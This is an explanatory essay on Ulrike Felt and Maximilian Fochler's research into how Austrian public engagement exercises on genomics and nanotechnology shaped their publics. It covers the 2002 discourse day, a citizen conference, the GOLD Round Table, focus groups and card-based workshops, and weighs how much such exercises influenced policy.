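# Ulrike Felt on public engagement and how participation exercises make their publics

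## What does it mean to say that an engagement exercise makes its public?

Ulrike Felt is a professor at the University of Vienna in science and technology studies, the discipline that examines how research works and how it enters politics and daily life. Maximilian Fochler wrote a doctoral thesis under Felt's supervision and has headed the university's department in the field, according to EASST, the discipline's European association. During the 2000s they and their colleagues studied public engagement exercises, organised events in which citizens discuss science or technology, often with experts or officials. In "Machineries for Making Publics", a 2010 article in the journal *Minerva*, Felt and Fochler argue that such an exercise shapes its public rather than finding one ready-made, and that the people who attend then accept, resist or change the role the organisers have laid out for them.

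### From deficit to dialogue

The events they studied belong to a turn in European science policy around 2000. Felt, Fochler and Strassnig (2003), in *Evaluierung des »Diskurstag Gendiagnostik«*, trace the previous phase to the mid-1980s and the Royal Society's programme on the public understanding of science. That phase rested on the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology mainly because they know too little about it. Governments therefore tried to teach the public, and ran regular surveys such as the EU's Eurobarometer to track what people knew and thought. The results disappointed them. In a growing number of case studies, better-informed people formed more differentiated opinions, with subtler reasons for rejecting a technology, rather than simply approving of it.

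Policymakers began to speak of awareness, participation and dialogue in the EU's fifth research programme and in British and EU policy papers of 2000 and 2001. Fochler (2007), in *Participating in which Kind of Governance?*, is somewhat suspicious of the motives for this change. He quotes a 2003 editorial in *Science* in which Alan Leshner conceded that "simply trying to educate the public about specific science-based issues is not working" and called for an honest exchange in both directions. Fochler sees a worry about trust behind this call, since the BSE scandal, the rejection of genetically modified food and a string of fraud cases had hurt the standing of science, and dialogue seemed a way to repair it. But he also finds in the editorial the argument that where the consequences of research are uncertain, expertise alone cannot settle which path to take, so other people's values have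 a legitimate place in the decision.

In 2003, Felt and colleagues wrote that Austria still had very little experience with open, dialogue-style events. They also doubted that it could simply import a format from elsewhere, because people make sense of science through local experience and institutions.

### A machinery, a role, and what people do with it

Felt and Fochler's argument in *Minerva* starts from the setting. An engagement exercise consists of an invitation, a room, a timetable, a moderator, rules about who speaks when, and usually an expected product such as a list of recommendations. They treat this whole arrangement as a political machinery, so the room and the timetable are already political before anyone has voiced an opinion about genes. The phrase goes back to the sociologist Andrew Barry. His *Political Machines* (2001) examined how technical arrangements, including interactive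 museum exhibits, help govern people and form them as citizens.

Inscription comes next, which means building an expected role for participants into the design of the exercise. Felt and Fochler took the term from Madeleine Akrich, who argued in "The De-scription of Technical Objects" (1992) that engineers build a picture of the future user into the things they make. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit for African countries, designed with fixed-length wires and non-standard plugs so that owners could not tamper with it. Its designers had imagined a user who switches the light on and leaves everything else alone. The design of an engagement exercise similarly gives participants a role. For example, a raised stage and rows of seats make most of those present into listeners, while a demand for a joint report makes them into something like a jury.

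The role organisers give participants includes both how to behave in the room and how they relate to what Felt and Fochler call "the public at large". Participants may count as a sample of the population, as its spokespeople, or as individuals who happened to be curious, and the same statement from the same person carries different weight in each case.

Akrich's users did not always behave as the engineers had imagined, and neither do citizens. De-scription is what participants do with their role in practice. Felt and Fochler write that participants "appropriate, resist and transform" the role, and in doing so work out who they are as a group and how they differ from people who did not take part. Here the article draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued in "Making Up People" (1986) that a new category for people, such as multiple personality, opens up a new way of being a person,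 which people can then take up. "Concerned citizen" and "layperson" (a participant who does not work as an expert on the technology) are such categories too, ordinary as they seem, because few people are laypeople in genetics until somebody seats them opposite a geneticist.

Felt and Fochler compare four kinds of event in Austria. The 2002 discourse day gave visitors the role of an audience that could question a panel. At the 2003 citizen conference, a small group of laypeople were asked to question experts and reach a judgement on behalf of citizens in general. The Round Table brought citizens and genome researchers together for repeated whole-day conversations, and in the focus groups people were asked to discuss medical technologies for the benefit of social scientists. The comparison excludes Austria's second discourse day, in 2004, and its second citizen conference, on energy policy,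 in 2007.

### The discourse day on genetic diagnosis

The discourse day is the most detailed example of how an exercise makes its public, because Felt, Fochler and Strassnig evaluated it at length for the ministry that had organised it. On 24 October 2002, the Austrian ministry of education, science and culture held a twelve-hour public debate on genetic testing in the cinema of Vienna's Natural History Museum. The event accompanied GEN-AU, the ministry's genome research programme, and the ministry ran it with a platform for dialogue on gene technology and a communications agency. Its stated aim was a broad discussion. Three rounds of short talks and discussion covered free choice and counselling, data protection, and the wider consequences for society, followed by a panel debate in the evening.

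Felt and colleagues observed and recorded the day and interviewed 51 participants for about ten minutes each. Afterwards they held 12 longer interviews and two focus groups of six and seven people. They had also sat in on planning meetings in the weeks before the event, so they knew what the organisers intended.

About 200 people came. The organisers' lists had 108 names, and some 80 pupils also came. Judging by the academic titles on the lists, about two thirds of those who had signed in held a university degree. The share was the same in the short interviews, compared with 7% in the Austrian population. Nearly half of the 51 interviewees had a professional reason to be there, and just under a quarter had a genetic condition, were close to someone with one, or belonged to a self-help group. Nineteen mentioned an interest in the topic, but only 6 had come out of interest alone.

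Nobody refused the general public entry, but the wording used to announce the event filtered people out beforehand, in ways that must have looked harmless to professional conference organisers. The invitation for written contributions carried the English title "Call for Papers", which means nothing to most people outside a university and sounds forbidding to many who can guess its meaning. "Diskurstag" was an invented word. One participant, who had liked the slogan "We have to talk!", took "Diskurstag" to mean an event for insiders.

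Registration made matters worse. By one participant's account, the website first asked whether visitors wanted to submit a paper, and explained only further down that people without one could come too. The participant wondered whether they were still allowed to attend, registered anyway, and said their own parents would never have dared. The organisers had relied mainly on the web and e-mail for publicity, but when interviewees explained how they had heard of the day, these accounted for only 11 of the 55 answers. Personal invitations and word of mouth accounted for 33, newspapers for three and radio for none. People therefore heard about the day through the professional networks they belonged to.

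The schedule also affected who could attend. Except for the evening panel, the programme ran during working hours on a weekday, so a geneticist could attend as part of the job, but a shop assistant would have had to give up a day's holiday.

Technical language further divided the participants once they had sat down. Speakers used "informed consent", "slippery slope", "thalassaemias" and "PSA test" without explanation. Reactions to Gerd Utermann's opening lecture split almost perfectly by prior knowledge. Listeners who knew some genetics mostly praised it, though one found it very basic, while the pupils could not follow it at all. Felt and colleagues describe how laypeople who heard an unfamiliar term had to either keep quiet and lose the thread or admit their ignorance in front of a hall full of people who seemed to know.

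Selecting participants in these ways makes a public only in a fairly modest sense. In a stronger sense, the exercise also made its public through how it treated the people who got in. The pupils are the clearest case. A biology teacher had told them to behave like normal participants, but the organisers seated them at the very back. One pupil made a comment and received no answer. The same pupil and a friend overheard someone a metre away say that people who neither worked in the field nor had a personal stake had no business being there. One of the pupils described the day as public, but not really public. The pupils were probably the closest in the hall to the broad public that the organisers said they wanted, yet other participants treated them as intruders.

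De-scription also took place during the first round, when the moderator invited questions and proposed to collect two or three at a time. A woman who had answered the Call for Papers objected that the organisers had asked her to summarise her text in three minutes, which was not a question. The moderator assumed she was about to deliver a counter-lecture. She insisted, someone from the organising platform called out that it was a contribution to the discussion, and the moderator gave way and took such contributions before the questions. For a few minutes, the division between speakers with positions and an audience with questions broke down. Felt and colleagues sensibly treat the episode as a misunderstanding and recommend clearer instructions. In the terms of the later article, the participant also turned down the role of questioner and obtained a better one.

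Two others, Johanna Riegler and Eva Maria Knoll, resisted in writing, answering the slogan with a contribution titled "Who has to talk?", in which they asked whose economic and research interests lay behind the urgent invitation. But most visitors seem to have accepted the role they were offered. When the interviewers asked what people expected from the day, 21 answers named information and 20 an overview of the debate, while four mentioned putting forward their own view and one mentioned political influence. Felt and colleagues leave open whether these visitors did not want to take part in decisions or did not recognise the day as an occasion for it. They suspect that people often said "information" when they had no clear expectation. Most of the visitors, 32 of the 51, also approved of how the day ran.

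The interviews at the museum could not include people who stayed away, so everyone who described the registration page as a deterrent had got past it. Felt and colleagues infer its effect on the others, and say only that the barriers "presumably" reduced attendance. They also sought out interviewees who had spoken up, rather than choosing at random. It remains possible that a plainly worded event on a Saturday would have drawn much the same crowd, because few Austrians were thinking about medical genetics in 2002. Of the 1,781 newspaper articles on DNA analysis that the team collected, 1,128 dealt with its use in criminal investigations and court cases. The evaluators acknowledge that organisers cannot count on the broad public already being interested in gene technology and that somebody has to create that interest first, which is already close to the 2010 argument.

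### The citizen conference of 2003

A year later Austria tried the citizen conference, a format that directly addressed the problem of selection. It follows the Danish consensus conference, in which organisers select a panel of laypeople, prepare them on the topic, let them question experts, and ask them to write recommendations. The first Austrian one was about genetic data. Laypeople could hardly be sidelined, because the event centred on them.

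Fochler attended the public part and remembers a hall for several hundred people with about fifteen others scattered across it, ten of them journalists or social scientists and five relatives of the panel. The laypeople read out prepared questions and the experts answered different ones, which Fochler compares to absurd theatre, with a moderator gesturing between two groups of actors. The panel and moderators also struggled to say what was special about genetic data and drifted into a long discussion of their mobile phone contracts.

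This is one man's recollection, told to explain how he came to his thesis topic, so it should not carry much weight as a verdict on the conference. It does show how little a role on paper guarantees. The format gave laypeople the right to set the questions, but by Fochler's account the experts undermined that right by answering whatever they thought important, which suggests that experts, too, can de-scribe a role. The phone contracts may have been the panel's way to understand an abstract problem through a case of personal data that everyone in the room knew, rather than the failure of focus they sound like.

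### If every public is made, which one is better?

This account makes it hard to justify calling the discourse day's audience skewed. If each exercise makes its own public, the discourse day made one too, with many biologists and few shop assistants, and there is no true public to compare it with. Comparing its audience with the 7% of Austrians who held degrees seems to bring back the ready-made public that Felt and Fochler deny.

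Part of the answer is that a population is not yet a public. The 7% is a fact about residents, and comparing it with the audience shows who had access to the event, without assuming that eight million residents already shared a view on genetic testing. An evaluator can also hold the organisers to their promise of a broad discussion. Felt and colleagues do so in their recommendations, which say that organisers who want a discussion among experts should declare it. This standard works, but it is low, because an exercise that openly invited only geneticists would meet it.

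Kathrin Braun and Susanne Schultz offer a way to compare exercises without measuring them against a true public. Their 2010 article on participation in genetic testing policy in Germany and Britain, "... A Certain Amount of Engineering Involved", distinguishes four publics that organisers construct: a general public, whose opinions they collect or inform; a "pure" public of laypeople with no stake; an affected public of patients and relatives; and a partisan public of organised groups with a position. Each gives some people a place to speak from and denies it to others. These categories help explain the Austrian events. The discourse day promised a general public but ran on terms that suited professionals and affected people, so the pupils had no place in it. A citizen conference is built for the pure public, so a patient with twenty years' experience of a hereditary disease has no seat on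 the panel. Neither design is neutral, but an organiser who understands whom each excludes can at least choose between them knowingly.

The participants could help supply the standard. The evaluators of 2003 tried something like this in what they called a symmetric evaluation, where the views of everyone involved help to shape the criteria, and neither the ministry nor the scientists fix them beforehand. Marres and Lezaun, who write about how objects and devices draw people into politics, similarly hold that the values and criteria particular to such publics emerge as the public takes shape. But people who never came contribute no criteria, and an audience of graduates may be quite content with a day designed for graduates.

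Asking how well an exercise dealt with its issue doesn't help either, because the exercise also shapes the issue. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) criticise practical work on participation for neglecting studies, including Felt and Fochler's, which find that publics, issues and models of participation are not given in advance. The discourse day supports this finding. Its organisers put free choice and counselling first, and the discussion kept returning to the individual patient's decision for the rest of the day. The consequences for society came last, when, as one participant complained, everybody was tired. The order of the programme did much to turn genetic diagnosis into largely a matter of personal choice by evening.

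So the objection has some force. An organiser can use the theory to identify which people a design leaves out, what role it gives the rest and which version of the issue it favours. But judging one exercise better than another requires a further premise, for example that people who must live with a technology should have an equal chance to speak about it. Anyone who relies on that premise has to defend it on political grounds.

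## How did citizens discuss genomics and nanotechnology in settings the researchers built?

Felt, Fochler and their colleagues also designed their own events, which put them in the position of the organisers they had been evaluating. These events included the Round Table, the focus groups and, later, four workshops where people used cards to discuss nanotechnology.

### The Round Table

GOLD stands for Genomics Of Lipid-Associated Disorders, an Austrian consortium that studied how cells take up, store and release fats. The project "Let's talk about GOLD!" invited citizens to discuss this research with the people doing it. According to *Let´s talk about GOLD*, a page by the partner institute IFZ, the project ran from 2004 to 2007 with funding from GEN-AU, the genome programme behind the discourse day.

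Fochler, who worked on the project, describes it as an experiment in upstream engagement, which means public discussion held early, while the direction of the research might still change. The consortium was far from developing any drug, but its project description already mentioned obesity, diabetes and heart disease, so laypeople had something they could relate to.

The team adapted a format from the Swiss foundation Science et Cité. Scientists were participants like everyone else, whereas in a consensus conference they mainly supply expertise. Nobody had to produce a final report. The moderator stepped in only to keep the discussion fair and roughly on topic.

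Fourteen laypeople and the scientists met for six whole days over eight months, in a seminar room at the scientists' laboratory. Thirteen scientists took part at some point, eight of them regularly. The first three meetings dealt with the genome project and included a laboratory visit. The participants chose the media, ethics and regulation as the topics of the other three, and the team invited a journalist, an ethicist and an official to match. The laypeople then met a seventh time without the scientists. The team interviewed everyone before the first meeting and after the last.

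To find laypeople, the team put up posters and leaflets in places such as museums, sent out bulk mail and advertised in a local newspaper. It chose applicants for a variety of experience and achieved a fair balance of age and gender, but the group's distribution of degrees was nearly the reverse of the Austrian population's. Fochler plausibly attributes this to the arcane subject, lipids, and the six days required. "Layperson" was also a loose category, because the group included people with diabetes and a technician who built diagnostic machines. Among the scientists, all the project heads were men, nearly all the doctoral students were women, and the junior researchers seldom spoke unless someone addressed them.

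### Mice and the fat pill

Most of the research groups bred mice, modified them genetically and eventually killed them. This troubled many of the laypeople, and one of them doubted that curiosity alone could justify it. But they mostly said so in small groups or interviews, because criticizing animal experiments in the full meeting would have meant attacking the scientists present. The disagreement surfaced instead as a dispute over whether the laypeople could visit the mouse stables. The scientists first refused, citing the law, the animals' health and the smell, and the laypeople began to wonder what was in the cellar. Eventually they saw part of the stables and talked to a scientist who worked closely with the mice. This seemed to settle the matter for many of them, though they went on asking about alternatives.

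Fochler attributes this closure to trust in particular people. The scientists spoke of how hard they found it to hurt and kill the animals, and the laypeople took this as a sign of conscience. Strassnig (2008), in *Ethics is like a book that one reads when one has time*, a thesis on the same discussions, describes a shift from the authority of knowledge to the authenticity of those who produce it. This kind of settlement is limited, because a researcher's distress is evidence about the researcher, with little bearing on whether the experiment was worth doing. The debate also never widened from this one project to how society should govern such research.

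In the debate about consequences, the scientists presented obesity as an epidemic that genetic research might help to solve, since advice to exercise and eat less had obviously failed. Some laypeople disputed the premise. One complained about the hype around being young and slim, and said that some fat people did not want to lose weight. Others asked whether a project on malaria, which would help poorer countries, would have found funding as easily.

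The group soon began to use the name "fat pill" for the drug that might one day come out of the research. Some feared that it would increase the pressure on fat people, and that the state might make it compulsory to save on health costs. Others would have welcomed it to help with their own weight. Still others agreed that obesity was a problem but preferred gentler remedies, such as nutrition classes or a tax on fatty food. Felt and Fochler later returned to the debate in "Slim Futures and the Fat Pill", a 2011 article in *Science as Culture* about how citizens imagine innovation and its governance.

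Whatever they thought of the pill, most laypeople wanted to know who would take responsibility for its effects. The scientists replied that they would not. Fochler analyses their replies as boundary work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how scientists mark off their territory from everything else, in this case to keep outsiders from having a say in it.

The scientists mainly drew a boundary between basic and applied research. When the ethicist suggested that all research rests on moral assumptions, a scientist retorted that he was confusing basic research with application, and that finding a gene was a long way from anything else. They also separated facts from values. One researcher pointed out that a typewriter can kill someone, but nobody would stop making typewriters for that reason. The laboratory wall was another boundary, since a scientist who kept mutants indoors felt in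 an entirely different position from one who planted modified crops in a field. Finally, the scientists distinguished their direct aim of identifying genes from society's long-term aim of reducing obesity, which other people would pursue later.

The laypeople struggled to answer these arguments in general but found them hard to believe in this case. One compared the scientists to a child who asks whether a parent will be home tomorrow, with five giggling friends standing behind, and explains that they "just wanted to know". Another noted that applicants for outside funding have to say what their research is for.

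One of the scientists argued that the discoverer of penicillin, misidentified as Pasteur, could not have known about resistant bacteria. It does seem unfair to hold people responsible for what nobody could have predicted. But an obesity drug was predictable, because the scientists themselves had cited the obesity epidemic to explain why their work mattered. They wanted credit for the distant benefits of their research but left responsibility for any distant harms to others, which is probably why the laypeople remained uneasy to the end.

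The scientists' refusal may not fully explain why the debate about the pill stayed open. The laypeople could visit the mice and question the person who looked after them, but nobody could show them the pill, which did not exist, or the society that would take it. Even if the scientists had been as frank about the pill as they were about the mice, people might still have worried.

Upstream engagement generally faces this difficulty. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described it as a dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to know, but by the time they are clear, too much money and habit depend on it. A laywoman at the Round Table made much the same point: "You only know that it's too late when it's too late."

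In "Unruly Ethics", a 2009 article on the Round Table, Felt, Fochler, Annina Müller and Strassnig asked whether ethics could work from the bottom up, with participants rather than professional ethicists deciding what counts as an ethical question. They found that participants repeatedly limited open discussion by framing an issue narrowly, moving it elsewhere or closing it. The word "ethical" could also limit discussion. Once somebody called animal experiments an ethical issue, many participants, especially the scientists, concluded that ethics committees should deal with it. Strassnig also describes how participants delegated ethics to the law, or to an earlier or later stage of research. An organiser who puts "ethics" on the agenda may therefore encourage people to leave the subject to someone else.

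### Transplants and genetic tests

The focus groups belonged to a separate EU-funded project in eight countries. Fochler analyses the five Austrian ones, two on organ transplantation and three on genetic testing after birth, with seven to ten people in each. The team grouped people with experience of a technology, such as patients and their relatives, separately from those without. Felt moderated, no scientists attended as experts, and nobody received information beforehand.

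Austrian law treats everyone as an organ donor unless they have objected, and the state has no duty to tell them so. Most participants in the lay group learned this during the discussion, and one called it a "state of lawlessness". Others defended the rule because it saved lives. A young woman with a transplanted lung worried that public debate would lead more people to object and lengthen the wait for organs. The two sides disagreed about what the state was entitled to do with a dead body, but both assumed that the state could run the system. They saw few actors in it, all working towards the same end, and when they mentioned organ trading, they placed it in other countries, such as China.

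In the three groups on genetic testing, nobody used the word "state". Participants spoke of "politics" or "the politicians", and thought that companies, insurers and employers held the real power. They expected laws against genetic discrimination to fail because, in their experience, laws protecting women and disabled people at work had failed too. They also worried that test results could be copied and end up anywhere, and that people who fell ill would be told it was their own fault. Public participation seemed futile to them because there was no strong government to listen, and one participant called it wasted money. But in the transplantation groups, people thought participation might change the system, which is why some of them didn't want it.

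People trusted the government more with transplantation than with genetic testing, mainly because they saw transplantation as an orderly system built on solidarity and genetic testing as a market. The length of the rules had little to do with this trust, since Austria regulated organ removal from the dead in a single paragraph of its hospital law and gene technology in a law of about 80 paragraphs. Direct experience also mattered less than Fochler had expected, as patients and laypeople discussing the same technology pictured its governance in much the same way.

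Five groups are too few to show which feature of the technologies made the difference. Transplantation was older, the Austrian media celebrated its surgeons, and health insurance generally did not pay for genetic tests. Any of these could explain much of the contrast.

### Discussing nanotechnology with cards

Nanotechnology posed a different problem, because Austria had hardly any public debate about it for citizens to draw on. *Technology of Imagination* (Felt, Schumann and colleagues, 2012) presents IMAGINE, a card method the team developed to give people some material without lecturing them. The team held four workshops in November 2009 and January 2010, on medicine, food, information technology and surveillance, and consumer products. Each had six participants and lasted four hours.

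A seven-minute video introduced the topic, so that the moderator would not have to play the expert. Everyone then had a board and four stacks of cards, which the group worked through in order:

| Cards | What was on them | Cards in the stack | Cards to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Views of people such as researchers, officials, campaigners and citizens | 6–7 | 1 |
| Application | Existing and imagined products, with a picture | 6–7 | 2 |
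| Issue | Ethical, legal, health and other questions | 23–31 | 3 |
| Future | Short statements about what might happen | 17–21 | 2 |

In each of the four rounds, participants read the cards in silence, placed their choices on the board, explained them to the others, and then held an open discussion. In the last two rounds they could also write their own cards. The group did not have to agree on anything.

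This order of play moved people from individual to collective positions and back. As they explained their choices, they discovered who had picked the same cards and began to discuss those, until the next stack returned everyone to silent reading. People who picked the same card did not always agree. Most of the surveillance group chose one asking whether ethics should play a bigger role, but some meant decent behaviour by the people in charge, while others wanted a moral authority that could restrain technology. One man, who presented himself as an expert, refused to put any cards on his board. In the terms of the *Minerva* article, he "de-scribed" the role of a citizen who needs help to form an opinion.

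The cards also made criticism easier. When one man read out an industry expert's claim that nanoparticles in sunscreen would "probably" not get through the skin, he grew angry at the expert's arrogance, and others joined in. Felt and colleagues doubt that Austrians would often speak like this to an expert's face. The cards protected participants from each other's criticism, too. When someone objected sharply to one woman's statement, she replied that "the card said so".

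### How people judged nanofood

In the food workshop, participants who preferred organic food saw at once that nanofood did not fit the way they ate. They chose their cards quickly, made annoyed comments during the silent phases and barely changed their minds in four hours. Most participants across the workshops were less settled and looked for cards that gave both advantages and drawbacks. One said that enriched food would be "not bad at all" if it tasted neutral.

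*Nano is like* (Schwarz 2014), a thesis on the four workshops, examines the comparisons people used to argue for or against such products. When participants imagined nanofood being accepted, they compared it to light products and probiotics. Others countered by comparing it to genetically modified food, and argued that nanofood was strange and unnatural.

Participants argued over whether to expect food labelled "with nano" or "nano-free", which shows why it mattered which comparison prevailed. The words "with nano" would attract buyers if nanofood is like probiotic yoghurt, but would warn them off if it is like genetically modified food, in which case "nano-free" would be the label that sells. The method did not include a vote, so the group as a whole neither accepted nor rejected nanofood, but the comparisons show what each side thought was at stake.

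Nobody in the food group picked the card about nanomaterials in packaging. When the moderator asked about this, participants explained that other cards had mattered more to them, so leaving the card out did not necessarily mean they were unconcerned about packaging.

Schwarz found similar contests elsewhere. People discussing a chip to improve human performance compared it with drugs and doping when they rejected it, and with mobile phones and pacemakers when they thought it might catch on. The history of nuclear power was especially important. Austrians had built a reactor at Zwentendorf and then voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Felt and colleagues report that memories of the anti-nuclear movement helped participants imagine refusing a future technology too. People had less to compare more speculative products with. Four members of one group chose a card about a "nano louse", a tiny robot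 that would repair the body from inside, but the group hardly discussed it.

Felt and her colleagues later turned the cards into a general method, with advice for researchers who want to write their own sets. Another version, IMAGINE RRI, is for life scientists reflecting on responsibility in their work.

### What groups this small can show

We can't infer from these numbers what Austrians in general thought. The Round Table had 14 laypeople, and the card workshops had 24 participants, whom the team selected from the 51 people who answered its flyers. Everyone had volunteered. The Round Table included no members of religious or cultural minorities, and Fochler admits that the focus groups represented "the dominant cultural majority". Self-help groups, including some for breast cancer, turned down the invitation to discuss genetic testing, saying it was "not an issue" for them. He suspects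 that they feared stigma. If he is right, the focus groups missed some of the people with the most to lose from a public discussion.

Small groups are better for studying how people reason and what stops them. A few cases are enough to show that laypeople can argue without preparation about who governs a technology, or that a scientist can end a discussion by calling the work basic research. Measuring how often either happens requires other methods.

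The settings also shaped what people said. Fochler found much sharper disagreement in the focus groups, where there were no scientists to offend, than at the Round Table, and participants in the card workshops were openly angry at experts they encountered only on paper. The topics and the people also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits Felt and Fochler's theory, which applies to the researchers as much as to any ministry. For the Round Table, the researchers had chosen to meet in the scientists' own building and to let the moderator say little, and the public they got was polite. Without the interviews and small groups, they might well have concluded that hardly anyone was concerned about the mice.

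## Do such exercises shape policy?

An engagement exercise can have several kinds of effect. Officials may change a decision, or newspapers and other citizens may take up the issue. Researchers may come to see their work differently, and participants may learn something or change their minds. These effects are easy to confuse. For example, everyone Felt and colleagues interviewed about the 2002 discourse day on genetic testing said they would attend another one. That is evidence that visitors liked the day, but not that any official acted on it.

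Scholars don't always mean the same thing by "effect". Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) observe in *Deliberation and Policy-Making* that some studies examine what a national authority later decided, while others look for changes in a regional administration.

### What participants thought the Round Table was for

Felt and Fochler (2008) write in *The bottom-up meanings of the concept of public participation in science* that policymakers and academics had come to treat public engagement as "a kind of gold standard" but knew very little about what citizens thought of it. Felt and Fochler therefore studied what participation meant to the laypeople and genome researchers at the Round Table. Fochler sets out four readings in his thesis.

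At the start, most scientists and many laypeople saw the meetings as education. The scientists tended to think that the media had frightened people about genome research, and that seeing how science worked would reduce their prejudices. The laypeople could then pass on what they had learned. Although the participants had volunteered for a dialogue, this view again followed the deficit model. By the end, only a few laypeople and a minority of the scientists still strongly supported it. Some laypeople wondered what good it did to be informed by scientists if they refused responsibility for the consequences of their work.

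The moderator and the research team suggested that the Round Table could contribute to political decisions. To their surprise, neither the laypeople nor the scientists supported the idea. One layman argued that such debates belonged in parliament, where anyone could listen and see whose interests were at work. He compared a small group "hidden in a chamber" to the government's bioethics commission, whose conclusions people accept simply because the commission has reached them. A laywoman argued that average citizens should not decide anything beyond their horizon.

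Some laypeople preferred to think of the Round Table as a space for public discourse. In their view, if scientists, politicians and funders had to show their interests openly, they would also have to justify them, and no powerful actor could quietly steer the research. These laypeople saw themselves as neutral because they had no money at stake. Fochler points out that people who may have to live with a technology do have an interest in it, and that they give up this interest when they present themselves as neutral.

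Most participants could agree on the remaining reading, in which laypeople give scientists feedback or even supervise them. One laywoman described the participants as the "conscience" of research. Knowing little could be an advantage in this role, because people who had absorbed the scientists' way of thinking might stop asking naive and critical questions. The scientists could accept the role because it left them free to govern themselves. One of them thought that just being there and listening influenced scientists indirectly.

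This is weak evidence that the exercise changed researchers. It comes from a few scientists, interviewed by the people who had organised the meetings. Fochler himself reports no dramatic changes of opinion, only that both sides said they had encountered perspectives they had not considered. Scientists can have that experience without changing their experiments.

### Why nobody wanted to advise the government

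Fochler argues that the participants were neither apathetic nor just avoiding a responsibility. They generally approved of participation, and they rejected the political role for every lay group, including their own. He looks for the reason in how they thought science was governed.

Participants had looked for somebody responsible for the consequences of research and found nobody. One layman described a system in which scientists want prestigious publications, journalists want viewers, politicians want votes and businesses want money, and nobody considers the whole. Another said that everyone had pointed to someone else. Political advice makes little sense in such a network because nobody can act on it. Participants also worried that hidden interests would use their statement to justify decisions they could not influence.

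The focus groups partly support this explanation, because their members found participation futile only where they saw no strong government to listen. But the Round Table participants may also have had simpler reasons. Fochler takes the layman's remark that decisions should be made in parliament as a sign of how weak government seemed, but it could equally express an ordinary attachment to representative democracy. The layman could have objected to a secluded panel just as much if he had thought parliament was powerful. The laywoman's doubts about average citizens can also be explained without a theory of networks.

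The format probably mattered too. The participants had never experienced another engagement exercise, and Fochler notes that they hardly distinguished participation in general from the exercise they were attending. That exercise had no final report, and no minister was expecting one, so they had little reason to see themselves as political advisers.

Fochler also partly blames the research team. The researchers knew a good deal about how science and politics worked, but they held much of it back to stay neutral. He later thought they should have shared it openly and let the participants judge whether the team was being fair. If he is right, the moderation partly caused the participants' confusion about who governed genomics. Apathy is still the least convincing explanation, since these people gave up six days, but we can't tell from the Round Table whether they would have advised a government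 that had promised to answer them.

### What the discourse day left behind

At the discourse day, Felt and colleagues asked 51 visitors whether this kind of event could start a wider debate. Seventeen said yes, 17 said no, and 17 were unsure or gave no answer. Asked what effects they hoped for, visitors named a link to politics six times. Asked what they realistically expected, they named political attention only twice, about 5% of the effects they mentioned. About half of these expectations were pessimistic, most often that the day would not reach a broad public.

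The press coverage proved the pessimists right. Four newspaper articles were about the day, and two more mentioned it in passing. The articles mostly repeated what experts had said and hardly mentioned the audience or the disagreements. *Kurier* reported only that the opening speaker thought genetic tests were overrated, and *Der Standard* quoted an official who had not attended.

*Die Presse* mentioned the debate only to correct the audience. Its journalist dismissed the fear that people with a bad test result might be refused insurance, saying that no test could show such a thing for a very long time. The worried visitors understood the matter better than the journalist did. The evaluators point out that British insurers had been allowed to use existing results of tests for Huntington's disease since 2000.

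The organisers had hoped for better coverage because they had hired journalists as moderators and expected them to write about the event. They also set up four working groups to continue the discussion, which 50 people joined. Of these, 78% had a professional reason to be there and only two people gave no institutional affiliation, so probably hardly any were interested laypeople. Nobody had settled who would receive the groups' results or what that person would do with them. The evaluation appeared less than five months after the event, too early to detect slower effects, but it shows that the organisers had done little to make such effects likely.

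### What became of the citizens' recommendations

The lay panel at the 2003 citizen conference wrote a statement of about 30 pages on genetic data, which called for stricter data protection, among other things. According to Bogner (2004), in *Partizipative Politikberatung am Beispiel der BürgerInnenkonferenz 2003 (Analyse)*, the panel presented the statement to Andreas Khol, the president of the National Council, and the organisers had it sent to all 183 members of parliament. Politicians were complimentary at the handover, but Bogner found no recognisable response in politics afterwards.

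Radio and television provided some coverage, including an item on the late evening news and a radio programme of nearly an hour. Newspapers and magazines printed only nine pieces, about half of them months before the final conference. A similar German conference in 2001 received 32 newspaper articles. Editors gave Bogner several reasons for their lack of interest, including that they had already covered the subject at the discourse day. If so, the first attempt to start a public debate about genetic testing made newspapers less likely to cover the second.

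The panel itself had also agreed to keep information within the group. One member thought this was why so few people came to the public sessions.

Bogner blames journalists and politicians only in part. He found the statement unremarkable, closer to a record of the experts' answers than to a judgement by citizens. The panel did not explain how it had reached its recommendations or why it agreed on everything. By contrast, a German panel on stem cells in 2004 had set out four positions on the use of embryos. The Austrian topic was vague, and no political decision depended on it. A public relations agency organised the conference as part of a campaign to promote innovation and never made the conference's purpose clear.

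The laypeople learned a good deal about genetics, but the conference did not change policy. The panel gave parliament little that was distinctive, and parliament had not asked for it, so this case does not show that citizens' recommendations can't influence a parliament.

### How much influence should we expect?

Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, defends such exercises against critics who include Felt and Fochler. Technology assessment examines the likely consequences of a technology to advise policymakers, and the participatory kind includes citizens. Hennen, who works at an institute for technology assessment, admits that these exercises seldom have a visible influence on decisions. But he points out that independent scientific advice seldom does either. Politicians mostly absorb such advice as background knowledge, and it often makes their decisions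 more complicated. He therefore suggests looking for resonance in political debate rather than for changes in the law.

Hennen drew two conditions for such resonance from a comparison of 16 European exercises. First, the debate should still be open, with no decision imminent and interest groups not yet committed to firm positions. Second, the organiser should have a recognised role in advising decision-makers, as the Danish Board of Technology did. Exercises that academics ran on their own initiative had little resonance. The Round Table met the first condition but not the second.

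Hennen complains that critics often study exercises with unclear assignments and no public mandate, then draw conclusions about participation in general. This is a reasonable objection to generalising from Austria. But the two Vienna events don't meet even his lower standard, because they had hardly any resonance in political debate.

Hennen is more persuasive on whether experts simply overwhelm laypeople. Felt and Fochler described laypeople who concluded that they could not speak for the general public because they now knew more than other people. Hennen thinks these laypeople understood their role quite well, since the exercise was meant to find out what informed citizens would think. He also cites a study of seven citizen panels on genetically modified food, all of which wanted more caution than scientists and industry did. Organisers can steer a panel, but these panels evidently did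 not just repeat what powerful people wanted to hear.

In *Deliberative Impacts*, Goodin and Dryzek (2006) are more optimistic about the influence of what they call mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate and roughly reflect society's diversity. A mini-public may make policy directly, feed recommendations into the policy process or inform public debate. It may also test how a proposal would be received, build support for it, make it legitimate, or keep a check on officials.

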